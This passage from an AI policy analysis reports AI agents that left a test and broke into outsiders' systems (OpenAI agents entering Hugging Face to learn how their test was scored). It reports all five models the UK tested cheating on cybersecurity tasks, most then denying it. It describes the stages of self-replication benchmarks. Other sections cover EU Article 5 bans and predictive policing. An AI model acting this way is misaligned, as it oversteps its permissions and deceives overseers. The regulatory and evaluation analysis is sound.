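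### How the EU decides whether to add a ban

The European Commission's May 2026 review of Article 5 set out how it judges proposed bans. Even if the harm is obvious, a proposal must meet at least two conditions. It must address a new or emerging practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and that Article 5 does not already cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk well enough and marked the subject for monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a ban on systems *intended* to spread malware might not have covered them.

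The Commission looked for harm mainly in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from the news. The monitor listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30 per cent of all the incidents more closely, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly 750, involved practices that Article 5 covered or might need to cover. From these it identified one potential gap that called for further action: sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. The EU has since banned both.

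The Commission counted damage that had happened or was reasonably likely to result from an incident, which could include near misses. It excluded forecasts and incidents that it classed as hypothetical. This method suits practices that are already common, such as making sexual deepfakes, but it would never support a ban on a capability that has not yet caused harm.

It can also miss harm that has already happened, because the monitor counts incidents rather than victims. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) covers at least eight people in a single entry, as does the AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*. Automated labels can also be wrong. The OECD's entry on Detroit summarises three wrongful arrests, yet the accompanying explanation refers to "potential privacy and surveillance harms". The Commission acknowledged that the databases are incomplete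 and partly unverified, so it avoided precise proportions.

Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase is hard to interpret because AI may be doing more harm, or journalists may be covering it more.

### Evidence-based policy and the case for precaution

Researchers have debated how much evidence governments should demand. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more of it. The paper recommends encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

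*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Familiar, easily measured harms leave more evidence than unprecedented ones, and companies choose much of what they disclose. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper also recommends that governments start by gathering evidence, and proposes 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

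The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. It is harder to decide what developers may do while evidence is being gathered. The evidence may also lag behind the technology. For example, the one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons used models from mid-2025.

The usual argument for acting before harm is documented is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the principle would let a government restrict a capability before it had caused any deaths. Supporters add that a catastrophe would be irreversible, while a government could repeal a ban that proved unnecessary.

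The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risk also forbids precautions. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, limits on American models' hacking abilities also kept the victim from using those models. An unnecessary ban could also delay medical research, and a later government could not reverse the deaths that occurred in the meantime.

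This objection defeats a rule of avoiding every possible danger, but not a narrower rule that gives extra weight to irreversible catastrophes when credible evidence shows a path to them. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for the early part of such a path, in which agents leave a test and attack outsiders, and they justify strict limits now on how developers test and run such agents. A ban on the underlying abilities needs more support from forecasts, and a government that adopted one on this basis should say what evidence would lead it to lift the ban.

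Critics who reject every ban based on anticipated harm would also have to reject part of the case against facial recognition. Selinger and Hartzog mainly fear what police could do with a system that works, and evidence of false matches cannot prove that danger.

Near misses would help settle disputes of both kinds, because they provide evidence before the most serious harm occurs. Few laws require anyone to report them. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gomez and colleagues compared California's law on frontier models with the EU's AI Act. The study found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

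## Predictive policing and the difficulty of defining a banned use

The benefit of a use ban depends on which tools its definition covers, and "predictive policing" can mean either forecasts of where crime will happen or risk scores for individuals. The EU bans some of the scores but not the forecasts, while Santa Cruz, California, bans its own departments from using either.

### How the software turns records into predictions

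PredPol, a company from Santa Cruz, sold the best-known software for forecasting places. According to Route Fifty's *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020), it needs only three facts about each past crime, which are its type, place and time. The method comes from the study of earthquakes, as Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) explain in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. Burglaries cluster near a recent burglary much as aftershocks cluster near an earthquake. The software divides the city into boxes about 150 metres across and estimates the rate of crime in each:

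λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime there. θ is the number of further crimes that each crime tends to set off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. A box with a burglary yesterday therefore ranks above an otherwise identical box whose last burglary was in the spring. Officers get a map of the highest-ranked boxes before their shift.

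To score people, developers take the records of thousands of past offenders or suspects and note whom police arrested again within, say, two years. They then fit a formula that weights facts such as age and earlier arrests, and apply it to new people. The formula usually predicts arrest rather than crime, because nobody has a record of every crime. Developers therefore count an innocent person who is arrested again as a reoffender, but not someone who reoffends without getting caught.

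### Two districts with equal crime

Both kinds of software can learn from records that the police have skewed. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a month, and every patrol discovers five of them. For historical reasons, police begin with six patrols in North and four in South. Each month they move one patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Offences recorded in North | Offences recorded in South |
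|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |

By the fourth month, recorded crime is nine times as high in North as in the other district, although the actual amount of crime is the same in both. If police instead divided the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split would stay at six and four. The error would stop growing, but no one could detect it from the records.

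Dividing the offences by the number of patrols would give the same rate everywhere, since every patrol found five. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) propose a correction based on this principle in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. It requires good records of where officers went, and it works less well when the crime data also include crimes that residents reported.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The feedback loop should be weaker for burglary, because police mostly learn of burglaries from victims rather than patrols, so it is a strong objection to forecasts of drug crime but a weaker one to burglary maps.

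### Do the predictions work?

In the most favourable trial, in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues randomly assigned officers each day to patrol boxes chosen by either the software or a human analyst. Patrols that followed the software cut crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while those that followed the analyst had no statistically significant effect. Some of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. RAND, a research organisation, ran an independent trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant fall in property crime, though the police there did not apply the programme consistently.

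A much less favourable result came from Plainfield, New Jersey. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, published by The Markup, Sankin and Mattu (2023) compared 23,631 of the company's predictions from 2018 with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The analysis included only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols can't have lowered the success rate by deterring crimes.

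This shows that an officer sent to a box would almost always find nothing, but not that the software was worse than an analyst. Robbery is so rare that even the most dangerous box in a small city usually has none. The Markup did not compare the software with analysts, while the Los Angeles trial did. Place forecasts may well be better than an analyst's and still be of little use to a small police force.

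The evidence on scoring people is worse. Chicago's Strategic Subject List began in 2013 with 426 people whom police thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, largely because of whom they had been arrested with. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that those listed were no more or less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help people on the list, and the researchers suspected that some had used it to find suspects. The city's inspector general later criticised the programme for unreliable scores and for counting arrests that never led to a conviction. Chicago had dropped the programme by 2020.

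Almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain use technology to try to predict crime, according to Amnesty International UK. Its report *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 forces that had used tools focused on places and 11 that had used tools focused on individuals. Amnesty argues that these tools violate human rights and wants the UK to ban them. The report gives stronger evidence of how widely the tools are used than of how accurately they predict crime.

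### Article 5(1)(d), phrase by phrase

The EU's ban covers AI systems "for making risk assessments of natural persons". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so a tax authority may use AI to predict which firms will commit fraud. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that a sole trader might count as a natural person. The ban does not cover forecasts about places unless someone uses them to assess an individual, for example by scoring a man as dangerous because he lives on a high-crime street.

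The ban applies only to assessments of a person's risk of "committing a criminal offence". This excludes administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations and many tax irregularities. A government cannot avoid the ban simply by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because EU courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. But the guidelines leave an administrative investigation outside the ban even if it might turn up evidence of crime. The ban also doesn't cover assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim.

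The ban applies only if the score is "based solely on" profiling or on "personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The Act's preamble gives examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Because of the word "solely", a system that also relies on other elements may be legal, though the Commission would require those elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

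Finally, the ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, if detectives know that two suspects tried to buy guns on the dark web, they may use AI to combine the movements of the suspects' cars with forecasts of where robberies will occur. An exempt system used by police still counts as high-risk.

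The Commission stretches this exception when it applies it to courts. In one example that it regards as legal, a judge uses an AI tool to help decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. The tool's developers trained it on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, income and employment. The charge against the defendant may rest on objective facts, but the tool predicts what the defendant will do if released, and facts about the alleged crime do not verify that prediction.

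The ban therefore mostly protects people whom police have no concrete reason to suspect. This limit is defensible, since the Act's preamble appeals to the presumption of innocence, but it leaves out many of the people whom crime scores affect most.

### Santa Cruz's wider definition

Santa Cruz was among the first American cities to try predictive policing. In June 2020, its council voted unanimously to make it the first to ban the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). Mayor Justin Cummings argued that racial bias in policing gets into the data and then into the results, according to Good Times' *Was It Racist?*. The ban changed little for the police. KQED reported that they had stopped using the software in 2017 and that their chief supported the ban.

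The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) covers "software that is used to predict information or trends about crime or criminality". This includes predictions about who is likely to commit crimes, where and how often crime occurs, and whom predicted crimes would affect. The definition doesn't use the word "solely" or make an exception for human assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants other cities to stop police from using algorithms to choose communities or people for extra attention.

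The definition is so broad that, read literally, it covers a spreadsheet that projects next year's burglaries for the city budget. It also includes predictions about crime "in the past", which might extend to software that helps detectives link old cases.

The council can approve a tool by resolution, but only if it finds that the tool is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects everyone's civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". No vendor could honestly guarantee that a tool meets the bias condition. But the ordinance sets no test for bias and requires no outside review, so a future council that wanted the software could still make the finding.

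### Five tools under three definitions

The European Parliament proposed a broader ban in June 2023, before negotiations with EU governments produced the final Act. Parliament's version did not include the word "solely", covered administrative as well as criminal offences, and listed past criminal behaviour as a possible basis for a banned prediction. The table shows how all three wordings apply to five common tools.

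| Tool | Article 5(1)(d) | Parliament's 2023 text | Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary heat map | Allowed, unless police use it to score a person | Probably allowed if it uses no data about individuals | Banned |
| Reoffending score | Usually allowed if it supports a decision based on facts about past crimes | Banned | Within the definition, but binds only city departments |
| Gang database | Banned if it predicts crime solely from traits or associates | Banned if it predicts crime from a profile | Banned if software predicts crime, but a plain list is probably allowed |
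| Domestic-violence risk form | Usually allowed after a reported assault | Banned if AI scores the suspect | Banned if software makes the prediction |
| Fraud flag | Banned if it predicts a person's crimes solely from a profile | Banned for individuals, including for administrative offences | Banned if a city department uses it to predict fraud, but banks are free to use it |

The word "solely" can leave reoffending scores outside the ban. The Dutch probation service used one called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, investigators found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and risked discrimination, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec in a passage on the benefits of crime prediction. Article 5(1)(d) would probably not have stopped its use,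 because probation officers also consider a person's actual offences, so it took other laws and an inspection to address the problems.

Whether the ban covers a gang database depends largely on how people are added to it. The Commission thinks the ban would probably cover a police tool that rates children as dangerous because a sibling or friend has a high score. If the police add someone after a conviction for a stabbing, they are much more likely to be within the law because they are relying on a verifiable fact. A database that only lists suspected members, without predicting anything, could still seriously harm them, but a ban on prediction is the wrong law to address that harm.

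The domestic-violence form is the hardest case because its main purpose is to protect the victim. An officer asks about threats, weapons and earlier assaults to help decide whether protection is needed. If the officer adds up the answers on paper, none of the three bans applies. If AI does the scoring, the developer can describe the result as the victim's risk of being attacked instead of the suspect's risk of attacking. The two numbers could be identical, but Article 5(1)(d) refers only to the suspect's risk. Santa Cruz's ban also covers predictions about people affected by crime, so it prohibits the AI version even though that tool might save lives.

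Whether a fraud prediction is banned can depend on the kind of wrongdoing it predicts. A tax authority that predicts criminal fraud from dual nationality, birthplace and number of children would normally break Article 5(1)(d), and the Commission thinks it would also break the ban on social scoring. If the authority looked only for administrative irregularities, Article 5(1)(d) would not apply, though the ban on social scoring still might. Banks may generally profile customers to protect their own money. But when the law requires them to screen for money laundering, they can fall under Article 5(1)(d) unless they use only the data the law specifies and carry out the human checks it requires.

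### Can a reviewer or one extra fact get round the ban?

Adding a human reviewer should not make a banned system legal. The exception applies when a human assessment is *already* based on facts, so it should not cover an officer who starts with the score and then approves it. In a 2022 case about airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's highest court required people to check each automated match individually against objective criteria, so signing off on a list of matches would not be enough.

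It is hard to prove whether a score or a fact first made an officer suspicious. An officer who sees a high score can look for a suspicious fact afterwards and write the report as though the fact came first. People who review scores also tend to accept them. Spanish police can override VioGén, the country's risk tool for domestic violence, but they accept its rating about 95 per cent of the time, according to the New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024).

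A developer is more likely to get around the ban by adding one extra fact. Suppose a tool scores people by age, address and type of car, and its developer adds whether police have ever stopped them in the street. The score is then no longer based solely on the original traits. The Commission would ask whether the stop is a substantial element, but its guidelines set no minimum weight. A regulator could run the tool with and without the extra fact. If nearly everyone's score stays the same, the fact contributes very little. Even if the scores change a lot, the regulator still has to ask whether a stop that found nothing is linked to a crime.

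Lawmakers could close much of this gap by changing "solely" to "mainly" and writing that comparison into the law. They could also require officers to record the facts behind their suspicion before running the software, with a time stamp that a court can check. Those facts would have to concern the person assessed, which would rule out suspicion based on a brother's record or on what similar people did.

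Deleting "solely", as the Parliament proposed, would go much further and ban most reoffending scores. Some critics would welcome that. *Against Predictive Optimization*, for example, argues for a presumption against such tools. But judges and probation officers would still have to predict who will reoffend, using their own judgement, which can also be biased and is harder to test. A legislature that wants to ban these scores should name them explicitly in the law, after comparing them with the human decisions that would replace them. It could then make a separate exception for tools that protect victims.

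## Self-replication, weapons uplift and power-seeking: defining a dangerous capability

The EU's ban on crime prediction depends heavily on the word "solely". The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 use even looser words, forbidding AI that "substantially" helps people to design weapons or that acts to "unduly" increase its own power. The limit on self-replication looks easier to define, because whether a copy exists is a yes-or-no question.

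### Is copying a file self-replication?

The Beijing limit, as IDAIS published it, applies to any AI system able to copy itself without a person's explicit approval and help. It covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Read literally, the limit forbids ordinary file copying. A language model's weights are stored in a file, and an agent that can run commands on the computer holding that file could copy it and start a second model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that the copy is perfect, as it is when any program copies a file.

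Companies also copy models deliberately. A popular chatbot runs on many servers, and the operator's software starts more copies when traffic rises. Suppose the operator gives this job to an AI agent with instructions to keep the service running, and one night the agent starts another copy of itself. No person assisted, and it is unclear whether a standing instruction counts as "explicit" approval. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests based on much the same situation, in which researchers ask agents to balance a model's workload across machines and watch whether the agents replicate themselves. In a newer version, an automated process keeps shutting down the agents' services.

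That report uses a narrower definition, under which the agent must install a complete working replica, including the weights and the software needed to run them, on other machines without human supervision. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also requires the replication to persist and to work in different computing environments, and it grades models separately on replication and persistence.

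The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adds the condition that nobody explicitly prompted the model to copy itself. AISI leaves this condition out of a shorter account of the same work. Including it changes a red line from a rule about what a model is able to do into a rule about what it tends to do, so an experiment in which researchers tell a model to copy itself cannot show a breach.

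*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends starting with cases that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them. For self-replication, an extra copy on the operator's own servers is clearly acceptable, while a copy installed on a stranger's computer without permission is clearly unacceptable. An agent that rents a server with its user's money and keeps a spare copy of itself there falls in the grey area.

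A rule against copying to machines without authorisation would still allow ordinary software copying, but it would be a red line on behaviour rather than capability. Copying a file takes the same skill with or without permission, so a capability red line would have to target the harder skills an AI system needs to spread against people's wishes, such as getting into other computers and staying there.

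The Beijing wording also has gaps when a model creates a new system instead of copying itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes experiments on tiny models that produce a program for training an offspring, which is meant only to repeat the process. A harmless model of this kind would breach the wording because its offspring has similar abilities. But a powerful model that installed a much weaker one on thousands of computers might comply, because it would have neither copied itself nor created an equal.

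### How close AI is to spreading without help

AISI divides self-replication into four stages. A model has to obtain resources such as money and computing power, obtain its own weights, install itself on new computers, and keep running there for a long time. How hard it is to get the weights depends on the developer as much as on the model, because developers of closed models guard the weights, while anyone can download those of an open model.

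AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, around these stages. When it first tested five leading models, it found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. The obstacles included identity checks like those banks use on new customers.

On 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. They did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. It had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

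A model that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. AISI concludes from tests of this kind that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all the component tasks, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

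In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues had already claimed that systems built on two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, could replicate themselves. They warned of an "uncontrolled population of AIs". A later paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), acknowledged that existing evaluations had not found this ability. It explained that those evaluations had tested separate skills, whereas the new work tested the whole task.

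The dispute is mostly about the definition. Pan and colleagues may well be right that their systems crossed the line as the Beijing scientists worded it. But this is weak evidence of danger, because a model that copies itself to a computer it can already access has skipped much of what makes uncontrolled spread difficult. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the agent in such experiments already had this access. The paper, by the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports that AI models broke into test servers, installed working copies there and repeated the process from the copies.

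Palisade's test was harder but still artificial. The researchers told the models what to do and placed weaknesses in the servers for them to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved, compared the test environment to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He pointed out that malicious software has copied itself for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each copy would attract attention.

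Smaller self-replicating models would be harder to notice. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether AI could spread through cheap internet-connected devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. But these larger models needed separate computing infrastructure, and the tests made it easier to get into the devices, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. Anthropic roughly projected that small models could replicate by the end of 2026, but its researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

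The literal Beijing wording would therefore ban systems that already exist. A narrower definition could require that a system spread unaided across well-defended computers and that its copies survive attempts to remove them, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. This definition is closer to the danger, but a government that waited for a full demonstration might not act until after the first escape.

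### When assisted research becomes self-improvement

The same red line covers self-improvement, which is much harder to define than copying because AI already helps write its own software. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected a gradual change from tools that speed people up to systems that handle parts of a project, and then to systems that run whole research cycles themselves. None of these changes would have an obvious date.

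A law could prohibit AI systems from acting without human approval, but approval can become a formality. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 experiments overnight and a researcher approves the list in the morning without reading it. The laboratory has complied with the law, although the researcher has contributed almost nothing.

A limit on the share of work done by AI would not account for how important that work is. AI might write 90 per cent of the code while people make every important decision, or write only 10 per cent but include the decisive idea. Lawmakers could instead limit how fast models improve, which is closer to what worries supporters of red lines. But progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the increase came from AI's work.

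The most workable legal test is probably whether a system can run the full cycle of AI research by itself: choosing what to try, carrying out the experiment, judging the result and using it to build a better successor. Regulators could describe that cycle and test for it. The definition would not cover a laboratory where people still make one decision in each cycle, even if AI has made research ten times faster, so a government worried about speed would need a separate rule.

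### Uplift compared with what, and for whom?

The Beijing limit covers help with designing weapons and, in the part quoted by Silicon UK, help to "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". It forbids uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. Besides designing a weapon, a person who wants to make one has to find reliable information, obtain materials and equipment, and do laboratory work that written instructions may not teach. An AI system could help a great deal with planning but very little with the other steps.

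The size of a model's uplift depends on what the person would otherwise use. A model may provide a lot of uplift over a textbook, less over a search engine and almost none over another AI model that is already available. If regulators compare each new model with the one before, each increase in uplift might look small while the total keeps growing. If they compare it with the internet alone, they need a baseline group of people who work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that uplift estimates may eventually be possible only through experiments with recruited participants.

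The size of the uplift also depends on the user. A novice might gain more because they have more to learn, or less because they can't spot a wrong answer. A trained biologist can discard bad advice and ask better questions, while a government weapons programme may already employ people with more expertise than the model can provide. The Beijing text refers only to "actors", which could mean any of these users.

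A definition of weapons uplift also needs to specify how uplift is calculated. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success almost five times more likely. But odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and multiplying the odds by 4.7 usually multiplies the chance of success by less. This table uses invented baselines to show the difference.

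| Chance of success without AI | Chance with 4.7 times the odds | Increase in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

A legal ban on "twofold uplift" that doesn't specify whether the odds or the probability must double could forbid a model under one reading and allow it under the other.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

People may also be less capable in a laboratory than their written plans suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building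 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Four of its 77 members (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

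The partial results favoured AI somewhat. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

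Suppose a law forbids any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The estimate of 1.42 is below that limit, but the interval runs from a reduction in the chance of success to an increase well above the limit. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the interval implies about a one in seven chance that the true figure exceeds two. The data don't settle whether the model breaks the law, so the result would depend on the burden of proof. A regulator who had to prove a breach would lose, and a developer who had to prove compliance, as the Beijing signatories would require, would probably lose too.

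Too few people finished for a trial of this size to answer the question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 500 people to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

It would also take time, and developers release new models faster than researchers can publish trial results. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added during the study. The results appeared in February 2026. They are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but they can't rule this out for the much stronger models released since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case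 estimate.

The trial also does not measure a whole weapons project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than a real attacker would find it. But they tested beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners needed to see someone do the work. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. That finding alone does not establish uplift, which also depends on how many would have succeeded without AI.

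### Power-seeking: ability, tendency and conduct

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that the Beijing limit on power-seeking is hard to test. An agent might seek more computing power or faster access to information only to finish its user's task. The article suggests a definition that would cover any action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

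This definition is too broad. An agent that installs a useful program, learns to use a database or asks its user for a larger budget becomes better able to achieve later goals, and most people would want it to do these things. The definition no longer includes the word "unduly", which was vague but separated ordinary competence from a grab for power.

Researchers can look for at least three things. One is ability, meaning whether a model could gain money, access or influence if it tried. RepliBench measures some of this, since its tasks include obtaining money and computing power. But the abilities to raise funds, persuade people or manage computers also make an agent useful to a business, so a ban on them would cover much of the AI that companies want to build.

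A tendency is how often a model does something when it has the opportunity. AISI measured one in July 2026 by testing whether five leading models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. Researchers could use the same kind of test for power-seeking, a separate tendency, by checking whether a model takes access or money that nobody offered it.

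A law based on tendencies would have to set a permitted rate of dangerous behaviour, because no finite number of tests can show that the rate is zero. Even a low rate could produce frequent incidents. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and took unauthorised power in one of every 100,000, there would be ten incidents a day. The measured rate also depends on which situations testers choose, so a developer could get a better score by choosing situations less likely to trigger the behaviour.

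Observed conduct is what a system has done. For example, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes attacks on outsiders during AISI's tests to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conduct is the easiest of the three to prove, but a law that relies on it acts only after the event. Conduct also needs interpreting. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gained unauthorized access, but investigators concluded that the break-in was mainly an attempt to find out how their test was scored. A definition based on results would count this as power-seeking, while one based on motive might not.

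Power-seeking is the hardest of the three to put into law because a regulator can't identify it without deciding how much power an AI system ought to have. Self-replication and weapons work at least leave something a regulator can inspect. Lawmakers would do better to prohibit specific acts done without permission, such as using someone else's password, taking money or disabling monitoring. The OECD site's article also suggests a list of special cases, though only to clarify the general definition. A list of prohibited acts would miss an agent that gains influence by persuading its operators to grant it more and more access, because they would have agreed to every step.

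### Putting numbers on "meaningful uplift"

Many companies' thresholds have the same weakness as the Beijing text. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. Hong and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for lines that are "clear and verifiable" but does not define any capability.

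California's law on frontier models requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds set how severe an event must be, but they don't limit how much a model may increase its likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* emphasizes this distinction, treating a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself. The harm also depends on who tries to misuse the model and how well their targets are defended.

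The paper compares two proposals for supplying the missing numbers. For each concrete scenario, Murray and colleagues use past events to estimate a baseline for how often someone attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow. Experts then judge how a model's test scores would change each estimate, and a computer runs the scenario many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

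Here is a much simpler version with invented figures. If ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. Multiplying each group's chance by 1.42 raises the toll to 71. If easy access to AI also doubles the number of groups that try, the toll rises to 142. A threshold based only on the uplift to each attacker would leave out half of that total.

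Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and regulators can update it with new test results. A government could then require a pause or an audit when the estimated probability of serious harm passes a stated level. The method handles feedback poorly, such as defenders responding to attackers, and the number of probabilities experts must supply can grow exponentially as they add causes.

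Both methods rely heavily on expert judgement, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to be wary of it. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27 per cent with it, a 2.25-fold uplift. A regulator applying a twofold limit to that forecast would have banned the models, but in the trial the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it.

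## Whether to bind users or developers, and bans that bind both

A government worried about fake nude images could punish whoever makes them or stop companies from supplying software that makes them. The choice determines how many people the government has to watch and who suffers if it gets the rule wrong. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images, which has applied since 2 December 2026, does some of both and is the clearest example so far of a mixed prohibition.

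### What users know and what developers control

Far fewer organisations build general-purpose models than use them. Schwab and colleagues note that most leading models come from the United States and China. A regulator could keep in touch with every company that builds them, but not with every school, employer and person who owns a laptop. A developer's choices also affect every product built on its model. For example, whether a model can make sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training. The advantage of regulating developers shrinks when one publishes a model's weights, because anyone who alters the model and releases a new version becomes a developer too.

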